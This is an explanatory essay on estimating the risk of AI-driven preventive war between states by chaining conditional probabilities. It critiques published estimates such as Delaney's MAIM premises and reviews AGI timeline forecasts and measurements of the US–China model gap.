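# Estimating the risk of AI-driven preventive war by multiplying conditional probabilities

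## What a chained estimate of preventive war is

A chained estimate is a way to put a probability on an event that has never happened. An analyst splits the event into an ordered list of steps, estimates the probability of each step assuming all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results. Here the event is a war that one state starts because a rival is getting too far ahead in artificial intelligence. Analysts have no past cases from which to calculate a rate, but they do have evidence on some of the smaller questions. These include whether other governments can see who is ahead, whether missiles or hackers would stop the leader, and whether the world is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Analysts hope that combining several rough answers gives a better estimate than one guess at the whole.

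### Preventive and preemptive war

A state starts a preventive war to keep a rival from becoming stronger, when no attack by that rival is imminent. Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 is an example. Russia was completing the Trans-Siberian Railway, enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur. The political scientist Jack Levy lists all three as sources of Japanese fear in *Preventive War*. A state starts a preemptive war because it believes it is about to be attacked. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967. Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai and Israeli leaders feared an attack within days, though historians still argue over whether one was coming.

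The motives differ too. According to Levy, a state that preempts does not want war but thinks it has no choice, and it hopes to gain by striking first. A state that starts a preventive war does want war in the short run, because it expects to fight or bargain on worse terms later. Levy sums up this reasoning as "better now than later". Writers on AI sometimes don't distinguish between the two terms. For instance, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* warns of "pre-emptive war" before one state develops superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability in all strategically important fields), but this would be preventive war under the definitions above.

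A preventive attack is any forcible act with the preventive aim, from sabotage to missile strikes, whether or not a war follows. Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor was a preventive attack that did not lead to war between the two countries. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by several experts, Karl Mueller lists possible targets of a preventive attack on AI: laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves, and the people who build or finance them.

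### Why a coming shift in power can cause war

War destroys things that both sides value, so before a war starts there is usually some division of whatever is in dispute that would leave each side better off than fighting. States may still fail to agree on it because each side bluffs and misreads the other. But Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that two states can end up fighting even when they agree completely about who is stronger now and who will be stronger later.

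A rising state and a declining one can face what political scientists call a commitment problem. The rising state would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength, since the promise might prevent an attack today, and the declining state would gladly accept. But no court or world government can enforce the bargain, and both states know that the rising state will do better by demanding more once it is strong. The declining state therefore has to compare a war now, at today's odds, with a peace whose terms will get worse. Even if the rising state conceded everything in dispute this year, the concession might be worth less than what the declining state expects to lose in all the years after.

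Preventive war can happen without anyone being mistaken or malicious. The declining state may attack because it fears "the peace it will have to accept", in Fearon's words, after its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. Better intelligence and franker diplomacy can clear up a misunderstanding, but they don't solve a commitment problem.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in several kinds of conflict and concluded that a large and rapid shift in power triggers it. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can keep satisfying its rival with concessions it will still have reason to honour, but if the shift is large and rapid, keeping the peace would take more than it can credibly offer. Powell's formula for this condition compares the size of the shift with what the two sides save by not fighting.

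History supports the theory only in part. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power, and Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but he doubts that it produced the war by itself. Levy says he can think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient. He also notes that Britain did not fight the United States when the Americans overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century, and that the United States did not attack to stop the Soviet Union or China from getting the bomb. So a looming shift in power leads to war only if the would-be attacker also has a usable means of attack and leaders who decide to use it.

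### Why AGI might bring such a shift

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that a state with AGI would have a "country of geniuses" in every data centre it could build, a phrase they borrow from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The state could set them all to work on hypersonic missiles, drones or breaking into enemy networks, which would make the shift in power large. The shift might also be rapid, because the same systems could do AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human speed. They note that even if overall research went only ten times faster than today, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A small early lead could then become very large. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the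 writer Leopold Aschenbrenner as saying that in such an intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months could be decisive".

This argument leaves out the time it takes to turn a weapon design into military power. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that even a brilliant design needs factories, production lines and soldiers who know how to use the weapon. Building these factories and training these soldiers would slow the military shift even if the AI itself improved very fast, and would give a rival time to catch up or attack.

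The largest shift in power anyone has in mind is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. This would be very hard to achieve against a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries in many ways but still cannot escape nuclear retaliation. To escape it, the leader would have to find and destroy hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile shield with almost no leaks. Fearon thinks neither is likely, because thousands of untested parts would have to work the first time and the target could respond with decoys and hidden weapons. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also doubt that such an advantage is possible, but they add that foreign governments might fear it anyway, and that the fear alone could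 tempt them into preventive war. An estimate of the risk of war therefore depends more on whether leaders believe a rival could gain this advantage than on whether it is technically possible.

Hendrycks and colleagues build a policy on that fear. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for domination. The measures escalate from espionage and covert tampering, through open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, to broader hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that this standoff is already the default between the AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy, and that it could be stable if governments maintain it. A RAND researcher replies in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*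 that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A working MAIM regime would consist of threats of preventive attack, so any estimate of the risk of war has to allow for threats that succeed without being carried out as well as for those that fail.

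### The chain rule

The arithmetic behind a chained estimate is a standard result in probability called the chain rule. For three events A, B and C it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The second and third terms on the right are conditional probabilities: the probability of a step, given that all the earlier steps have happened.

Suppose a commuter changes trains on her way to work (the numbers are invented). Her first train runs late on 20 mornings in 100. On 10 of those 20 mornings, she misses her connection. On 4 of those 10, the next train gets her to work after her shift has started. The three conditional probabilities are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.40. Their product is 0.04, which matches the direct count: she is late for work on 4 mornings in 100.

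It is easy to use the unconditional probability for the second step by mistake. Suppose she also misses her connection on 2 of the 80 mornings when the first train is punctual, because of a crowd on the stairs. She then misses it on 12 mornings in 100 overall, so the unconditional probability, which assumes nothing about the first train, is 0.12. Multiplying 0.20 by 0.12 by 0.40 gives about 0.01, a quarter of the right answer. The conditional and unconditional probabilities are equal only when the first step makes no difference to the second, which will be rare in a chain about war.

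The chain rule is exact if the conditional probabilities are right, and the steps don't have to be independent. All the error in an estimate comes from the probabilities and the choice of steps. The product covers only one route to the outcome. The commuter could also be late because she overslept, and her total chance of being late includes that possibility.

The method comes from engineering. An event tree starts from a fault, such as a broken coolant pipe in a reactor, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, made event trees a standard tool of nuclear risk analysis, and analysts later built similar chains for nuclear war.

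### The five steps

The chain for AI-driven preventive war has five steps. The leading state is the one ahead in AI development, and the lagging state is the rival behind it.

1. AGI comes near.
2. Other governments see one state as the leader.
3. The lagging state believes that the lead is decisive, in the sense that it will give the leading state a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The lagging state has workable military options for stopping or delaying the leader.
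5. The lagging state's leaders choose force.

Written out, the estimate is:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(5 given 1 to 4)

The first three steps together describe the large, rapid shift in Powell's theory, as the lagging state sees it. The fourth covers the means to attack. The fifth covers everything that could still hold leaders back, and the nuclear age shows that these restraints can be strong. In the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, the United States "seriously pondered" crippling China's nuclear programme but did not attack it. As worded, the fifth step ends in a preventive attack. Whether that attack counts as a war depends on how the analyst defines the end event, which is the exact outcome, including actors and dates, whose probability the chain is meant to estimate.

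### What such an estimate is for

Few people who build these chains would rely heavily on the final figure. The more reliable benefit is that writing out a chain exposes assumptions that prose can hide. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney recasts the case for MAIM as three premises, with China as the lagging state. He estimates a probability of about 70 percent that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence, about 60 percent that China would then mount attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and about 60 percent that the United States would then back down. The product is about 25 percent.

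None of the three premises covers whether superintelligence comes within reach, so the 25 percent makes most sense as an estimate that assumes it does. Delaney calls the premises "largely independent", which the chain rule does not require and which is in tension with his own remark that China may be less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. His figures also imply a chance of about 17 percent that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 times 0.6 times the remaining 0.4), which he does not discuss. This is not the probability of war, since a state can refuse to yield without fighting a major war, but it is more relevant to the risk of war than the 25 percent.

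A chain also helps people find where they disagree. Patell and Guest remark that published views on the likelihood of preventive conflict vary dramatically, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. The total alone does not explain why. Of the five steps, Hendrycks and colleagues consider the third, fourth and fifth likely. They expect rivals to see a large AI lead as a threat to survival, to find sabotage feasible, and to act. The RAND critic of MAIM disagrees with them mainly on the fourth step. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then put the technology to better use, which would make the third and fifth steps less likely. Suppose two analysts both estimate 2 percent, one because AGI looks distant and the other because no attack would work. News of a sudden advance in AI should raise the first analyst's estimate far more than the second's.

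The same breakdown helps governments choose what to change. Halving any one factor halves the product, so it makes sense to look for the step that is easiest to make less likely. Mueller groups the ways to avert a preventive attack under three headings, which correspond fairly well to steps in the chain. Protecting data centres affects the fourth step, threatening retaliation affects the fifth, and reassuring the rival affects both the third and the fifth. Patell and Guest think even partial reassurance could be enough, because a real adversary would be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use one to destroy other states.

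The halving rule assumes that the other factors stay the same, but they may change. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, MAIM-style deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes. Better protection would then make an attack less likely to be workable, but an attack that happened anyway would be more likely to start a war.

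## Choosing the end event and writing the steps

The wording of the end event can change the estimate severalfold. In 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on whether armed conflict between the United States and China would kill at least 100 people before 2050. In November 2025 its forecasters put the chance at 49 percent. A commenter on the forum post *War between the US and China* cited the same question when it stood at 53 percent, but objected that 100 deaths is well below the threshold for a war. Two warships could collide and sink with 100 sailors aboard, for example, without either government escalating further. The commenter estimated the chance of a serious war between the two countries by 2050 at 10 to 20 percent.

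So it makes sense to work backwards. The analyst chooses the end event, lists the steps that lead to it, words each one, puts them in order, and only then looks for probabilities.

### Naming the end event

The end event could be a cyberattack, covert sabotage, an open strike, or a war with a stated death toll. Delaney lists ways China might attack American AI, from least to most severe: cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, unattributed sabotage, assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes, and nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the continental United States. He thinks the likelihood falls greatly as severity rises. A chain that ends in "a preventive attack" of any kind will therefore mostly measure the chance of hacking, which governments already do to one another. An analyst who wants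 to estimate the chance of war has to set a threshold, such as the 1,000 battle deaths that many conflict researchers use.

The forecaster also has to decide whether threats count as the end event. In September 2025, traders on *AI Warning Signs*, a question on the play-money prediction site Manifold, gave a 59 percent chance that before 2030 a state would commit or threaten aggression over another state's AI advances. That figure is less alarming than it sounds because a single explicit threat from a head of state or senior minister is enough under the question's rules.

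The attacker's purpose is harder to determine. In April 2026, during the war with Iran, an American-Israeli air strike hit the data centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. News agencies described the data centre as part of Iran's AI infrastructure. Traders on Manifold's *Will any data center be attacked to oppose AI development by 2030* then argued over whether the strike counted, because the title required the attackers to be opposing AI development, while the description required only an attack on an "AI-aligned" data centre. One trader thought the attackers only wanted to hit Iran's capabilities. The person who wrote the question replied that the attackers had certainly opposed Iranian AI development, but was still undecided in mid-April, with the price at 89 percent. Traders had a similar dispute over another Manifold question, whose rules required an attack on a data centre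 specifically. Some thought this excluded a data centre hit as one target among many in an existing war.

A war over Taiwan could cause the same problem on a much larger scale. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes a case in which American or Chinese leaders begin taking AGI seriously only after the fighting has started, and attacks on chip factories and data centres follow. Those attacks might have a preventive aim, but AI would not have caused the war. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, sets such cases aside, and a chain for AI-driven war should do the same.

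One way to check the attacker's purpose is to require the attacker to state its reason, as *AI Warning Signs* does. This is easy to verify but would miss a hidden saboteur or a government that invents a pretext. Alternatively, a panel could judge afterwards whether fear of the rival's AI was the main reason. *Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council" for forecasting questions that need this sort of judgement.

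The actors and the deadline are simpler to choose. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, since Russia can't otherwise compete in AI. A chain written for China leaves out that risk, so the analyst has to estimate it separately. The deadline can be a calendar date or a period after some other event, as in the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III*. Forecasters on that question gave a probability of 10 percent in December 2024. The question is conditional on AGI arriving, so a chain built to match it would omit the first step.

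An end event that meets these requirements could be "Before 1 January 2036, China attacks targets in the United States mainly to stop or delay American AI development, and at least 1,000 people die in fighting between the two countries within a year of the attack."

### Choosing, wording and ordering the steps

A step belongs in the chain only if the route to war requires it. To test a step, the analyst can ask whether the war could happen without it. "Chinese spies steal proof of the American lead" fails this test, because Chinese leaders could learn about the lead from published results and product launches. Including that step with a hypothetical probability of 50 percent would wrongly halve the estimate. The analyst can also omit a step that follows automatically from an earlier one, since its conditional probability is 1 and multiplying by it doesn't change the estimate.

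The five steps set out earlier end in an attack, so the end event above requires a sixth factor: the probability that at least 1,000 people die in the fighting, given that China has attacked.

Each step should be clear enough that an observer looking back from, say, 2040 could tell whether it had happened. "AGI comes near" is too vague, because people disagree about what counts as AGI and as near. A clearer step would be "before 2034, most members of a named panel of AI researchers judge that some developer will have AGI within two years." Published forecasting questions show ways to do this. In one question about AI-enabled cyberattacks, the RAND Forecasting Initiative accepts credible news reports that describe an attack as "AI-enabled", so nobody has to inspect the attacker's code. Under the rules of Manifold's *Will a data centre hosting AI be physically attacked*, an attack counts if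 it puts the site out of operation for more than 24 hours, which is much easier to check than "serious damage".

Steps about beliefs are harder to word, because nobody outside the Chinese leadership can see whether its members think an American lead would be decisive. But historians regularly settle such questions about past governments from minutes, memoirs and war plans, so an analyst can word the third step as something a historian could establish, such as "the Chinese leadership adopts the assumption, in its own planning documents, that the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage." To word the step this exactly, the analyst has to decide which event the probability refers to, which is useful even if nobody ever checks whether it happened.

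Each step should also contain only one event. "China launches an effective attack" combines a political decision and a military result, and the evidence for each is different. Chinese doctrine and past crises help show whether China would attack, while the attack's effectiveness depends on missile ranges and the layout of American data centres.

Putting the steps in the order of events usually avoids questions nobody can answer, because each question then starts from a situation the analyst can picture. If the chain instead began with the decision to attack, the analyst would later have to estimate how likely it is that AGI is near, given that Chinese missiles have hit data centres in Virginia. The order makes no mathematical difference, since P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(B) × P(A given B).

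It also shows how much time is left for the other steps. If the first step, AGI coming near, happens in 2033 and the deadline is the end of 2035, the others have to fit into two or three years, so their probabilities should be lower than if it happened in 2028.

Leaders act on what they expect to happen next. For example, China's decision to attack would depend partly on how it expected the United States to respond. That expectation belongs in the step about China's decision, and the actual American response belongs in a later step.

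### Delaney's estimate taken apart

Delaney's estimate is a good test of these rules because he published his definitions with his numbers. His premises, in brief, are that China expects near-total disempowerment (70 percent), that its attacks then delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent), and that the United States backs down (60 percent). He defines disempowerment as the Communist Party falling from power or China ceasing to be a great power.

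The three numbers divide the future into four branches.

| Branch | Calculation | Probability | How the branch could include a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 1 − 0.7 | 30% | China attacks for another reason, such as keeping up with the United States |
| China expects it, but no attack causes a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% | A strike fails to cause the delay, and the United States retaliates |
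| Attacks cause the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25.2% | The United States backs down only after some fighting |
| Attacks cause the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 16.8% | The two sides escalate |

Delaney's headline figure of about 25 percent is the probability of the third branch, a forced slowdown that the United States accepts, so it is mostly a chance of avoiding war. On his numbers, AI development slows by at least six months in 42 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.6), because that delay is his test for the second premise and does not depend on whether the United States then gives way. His description of the 25 percent figure as the probability of such a delay is therefore not quite right.

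The probability of the fourth branch is not a probability of war either, because cyberattacks alone can make the second premise true. If Chinese hackers corrupted a series of training runs and set American developers back by seven months, and the developers then repaired the damage and carried on, that would fall in the fourth branch without any physical attack. A missile strike that killed thousands but delayed American AI by only four months would fall in the second branch, which a reader would not expect to include a war.

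To calculate the probability of war from these branches, an analyst has to estimate how often each one leads to war. Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that the first branch never does, the second and third each do 2 percent of the time, and the fourth does 10 percent of the time. The total probability is then about 2.7 percent. If the fourth branch leads to war 50 percent of the time instead, the total is about 9.5 percent. Delaney's numbers are equally consistent with both totals.

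Both totals, like Delaney's 25 percent, assume that superintelligence is within reach. The first premise covers only what China would expect *if* the United States developed superintelligence, and a government could hold that view decades before anyone came close. If superintelligence had a 50 percent chance of coming within reach before the deadline, the two totals would fall to about 1.4 and 4.7 percent.

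The second premise breaks the rule about one event per step because it combines China choosing to attack with the attack succeeding. Delaney gives it 60 percent but does not say how much of the remaining 40 percent stands for China choosing not to attack and how much for attacks that fail. Without that split, readers cannot tell whether the 60 percent should fall if American companies moved their data centres underground.

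There is also some risk of counting the same doubt twice. Under the second premise, he suggests that the United States might credibly promise not to overthrow the Chinese government. If China believed that promise, it would be less likely to expect disempowerment, which would make the first premise less likely. Once the first premise is true, the promise has mostly failed already, so it should not reduce the second probability much further.

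His conclusion is also broader than his premises. He concludes that the United States would not develop superintelligence alone "because of MAIMing threats and/or actions". He notes that if Washington expected China to attack and expected to back down afterwards, its best course might be not to race at all, at least visibly. The threat would then have worked, but the second premise would be false because no attack would have delayed anything, so the product would exclude this success.

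Finally, the third premise depends on the second, so the last probability, 60 percent, has to apply to cases where China has already chosen to attack America, perhaps because America looked likely to yield.

### Other published chains

Few people have published such estimates, but a reader who commented on Delaney's original post gave 90 percent, 95 percent and 70 percent, for a product of about 60 percent. These estimates are much higher than Delaney's, partly because the reader changed the wording of the premises. The 90 percent is the chance that China worries enough about American AI to sabotage it, which the reader says China might do just to keep pace, without believing in a decisive strategic advantage. The 95 percent covers "lower tier" actions, mainly cyberattacks. The reader's doubts about whether sabotage would slow the United States down appear under the third premise, whereas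 Delaney put the six-month test under the second.

The same reader thinks China would be reluctant to launch direct strikes and puts the chance of such strikes at 20 percent. The reader gives about 17 percent for the extreme version of the whole chain. That figure matches 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.20, which leaves out the step in which the United States backs down. Multiplying 0.90, 0.20 and 0.70 gives about 13 percent. The reader puts little weight on the products because the steps are "very highly correlated".

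Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, wrote a chain for a different route to great-power war, one that starts with a smaller conflict such as a civil war or a border clash. They multiply four things:

- the rate of such conflicts
- the rate at which great powers get involved on opposing sides
- the rate at which their involvement escalates
- one minus the rate at which they manage to de-escalate

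A second formula covers indirect effects. It multiplies the normal rate of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis turns into war, and by a factor for how strongly smaller conflicts destabilise relations between the great powers.

Neither formula describes a preventive war, because neither requires anyone to fear a rival's AGI. AI only changes the size of the factors, for example when autonomous weapons hit the wrong target or when disinformation makes it harder for governments to talk during a crisis. Kempkey and colleagues also don't give a total probability. They judge each factor in words, using British intelligence analysts' probability scale, and warn that their judgements give the direction of a change and not its size. The judgements can't be multiplied, since "somewhat likely to increase" might mean a rise from 1 percent to 1.1 percent or a much larger one.

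Their direct formula also shows how easy it is to write a chain incorrectly. They write the result as the probability of great-power conflict *given* a smaller conflict, but the first factor they multiply is how often smaller conflicts occur. That factor doesn't belong in a probability that already assumes a smaller conflict. With it included, the formula gives a rate of great-power wars over some period instead.

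These factors are also hard to check against the historical record. The Cold War produced dozens of proxy wars, and none became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues credit successful de-escalation and argue that the pressure to escalate was high throughout. They cite, for instance, the 1,152 moderately serious false alarms that American early-warning systems produced between 1977 and 1984, but these are evidence about accidental nuclear war more than about proxy wars. The absence of direct war is equally consistent with weak pressure and with strong pressure held back by strong restraint. To distinguish between these explanations, an observer would need a way to recognise escalation that leaders stopped in time, and the factors as worded don't include one.

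### Other ways to divide the problem

Mueller gives no numbers and divides the problem into only two conditions. The AI race would cause more conflict between states only if it gave some leaders a motive for using force and deterrence then failed, meaning that those leaders decided force was a good idea despite the risks. His list of motives is wider than the fear of a decisive lead in the third step, because it includes hubris, hatred, confusion and a feeling of invincibility as well as insecurity. He assumes that wars do not start by accident, and he sets aside the possibility that AI systems start one by themselves.

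Using two conditions leaves fewer numbers to get wrong, but each condition covers a lot. "Deterrence fails" covers both whether an attack would work and whether leaders would dare to order it. Its probability also depends on the kind of attack. Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because the losses they would bring are so plain, while limited attacks may look safer, easier to hide and likely to bring smaller losses. An analyst who used his two conditions would still have to choose an end event before estimating the probability of the second.

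Patell and Guest attribute three doubts to a rival: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track for one, and whether it would use one to destroy the rival's state. These doubts divide the rival's fear more finely than the five steps do, because no step separately covers American intentions. The doubt about intentions fits best in the fifth step, since leaders who expect a dominant United States to leave them alone have less reason to attack.

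| Step | Delaney | Mueller | Patell and Guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI comes near | Missing | Background to the motive for force | Background to all three doubts |
| 2. Other governments see one leader | Assumed to be the United States | Part of the motive | Is the United States on track? |
| 3. The lagging state believes the lead is decisive | Premise 1 (70%) | Part of the motive | Is a decisive advantage possible, and is the United States on track for it? |
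| 4. It has workable military options | Part of premise 2 (60%), through the six-month test | Part of deterrence failing | Not covered |
| 5. Its leaders choose force | The rest of premise 2 | The rest of deterrence failing | Would the United States use the advantage to destroy the rival? |
| Further step: the attack becomes a war | Partly covered by the failure of premise 3 (40%) | Not covered | Not covered |

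*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI, which closely match the third, fourth and fifth steps. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, eliminating a rival's programme may not be feasible, and it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Similar divisions recur in works with different starting points, which is some reassurance that the five steps are not arbitrary but doesn't show that they are complete. All of these works are mainly about a state that fears a rival's progress, and preventive attacks by the leading state would need a separate chain of steps.

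It would be a mistake to multiply Patell and Guest's three doubts into the larger chain, because they are probabilities in the minds of the rival's leaders. If, for illustration, Chinese leaders gave each of the three a 50 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were, they would see a 12.5 percent chance that the United States would destroy their state. Whether they would go to war over that risk is a separate question, and they might. Patell and Guest suppose that a rival would hold back from preventive war if its fear were below some threshold, but they don't say what the threshold is.

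The third step should therefore include a threshold, such as "leaders think it more likely than not" or "leaders plan on the assumption that". Delaney writes "expect", which doesn't specify one. A second reader of his post, who thought the 70 percent was too high, predicted that Chinese leaders would monitor the possibility of disempowerment without assuming it would happen. That prediction makes the first premise false if "expect" is read strictly but true if it is read loosely, in which case the reader and Delaney may not disagree much.

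## Estimating the first three steps: AGI near, a visible lead, a lead believed decisive

### AGI comes near

For the first step, the analyst can use the earlier panel question of whether most of the panel will judge, before 2034, that AGI is within two years. The question is about the approach of AGI because a state that wants to prevent AGI has to act before it arrives. The step would therefore still have happened if the panel raised a false alarm in 2031, but not if AGI arrived with no warning.

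Two co-founders of Google DeepMind think AGI is close. In late November 2026, Shane Legg provisionally estimated a 65 percent chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Hassabis sets a much higher bar for AGI than Legg does, and has proposed testing whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity.

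The same person could give a high probability of AGI before 2030 under one of Legg's definitions and a low probability under the other. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, as he explained in an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thinking, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033.

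Other definitions concern jobs. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives a 25 percent chance that by 2027 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. That figure differs from Legg's 65 percent partly because of disagreement about the technology and partly because of the definitions, since handling a typical person's tasks is easier than doing the work of nearly all lawyers, engineers and accountants.

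Under the minimal definition, the first step may already have happened. Anyone who gives a 65 percent chance for the next 13 months has to answer yes to the panel's question. If most of the panel answered yes, the probability of the step would be 1.

Past forecasts give some idea of how far to trust these estimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. In December 2024, for example, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin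 your career?* (2026) that OpenAI published a computer-checked proof in September 2026 that settled one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. AI agents had found the proof. Todd had given such a solution a 7 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. If Hassabis's two to three years stretched in the same proportion, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035, just inside the deadline, though this extrapolates a long way from a short record. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, which bears on job-based definitions of AGI.

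Measurements of AI's effect on AI research are more useful for this chain than most forecasts, because the fear of a decisive lead begins with AI that improves AI. The evaluation group METR studied internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's progress on well-defined tasks at about twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

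The doubling is a rough figure. Depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow. That may make it harder to tell how near AGI is, which could leave a panel of experts divided.

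As an illustration rather than a forecast, an analyst could give the first step a probability of 75 to 95 percent, using the definition of AGI given at the start. The remainder allows for the possibility that progress stalls, that a war or political decision halts it, or that a panel cannot agree. The range for superintelligence should be lower and wider, since few of these forecasts cover it.

An analyst can easily change definitions between steps without noticing. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90 percent chance that AGI is near and a 40 percent chance that superintelligence is near. Suppose also that Chinese leaders would fear a decisive American lead only if superintelligence were near, and that the chance of their fearing it would then be 45 percent. The chance that superintelligence is near and they fear such a lead is 18 percent (0.40 × 0.45). A chain that starts with AGI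 must use 20 percent as the chance of fear given that AGI is near, which gives the same 18 percent (0.90 × 0.20). Multiplying 0.90 by 0.45 mixes the two definitions and more than doubles the answer, to about 41 percent. Multiplying Legg's figure for minimal AGI by Delaney's 70 percent would be the same mistake, because Delaney's figure assumes that the United States alone has superintelligence.

### A visible lead

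The second step is the probability that, if AGI is near, the Chinese leadership believes the United States is ahead by at least a stated margin, such as three months. The choice of margin matters because some current measures of the gap are above it and others are below.

Testers usually measure the gap by asking how long ago the best American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does this with a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

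P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the test results, then looks up when American models reached the Chinese model's ability. In spring 2026 the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. By then OpenAI also had GPT-5.5, whose odds of solving a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek's.

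In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied a similar method to another Chinese model. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, used that index and a commercial one from the firm Artificial Analysis to compare leading US models with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026.

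| Source | Chinese model | Months behind the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available at each date since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 overall and 4 in cyber tasks |
| scaling01, Epoch's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

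More recent figures suggest the gap is still a matter of months. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of one proprietary American model but remained 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a September 2026 Mozilla report that put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind.

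The two figures for Kimi K3 differ because the indexes weight different kinds of tests. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, which Chinese companies do well, while Epoch's index gives more weight to hard tests. The choice of test matters just as much within a single assessment. CAISI found GLM-5.2 almost level with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a mathematics contest (98.6 percent against 99.5) but far behind at rewriting software in another programming language (41.7 against 80.1).

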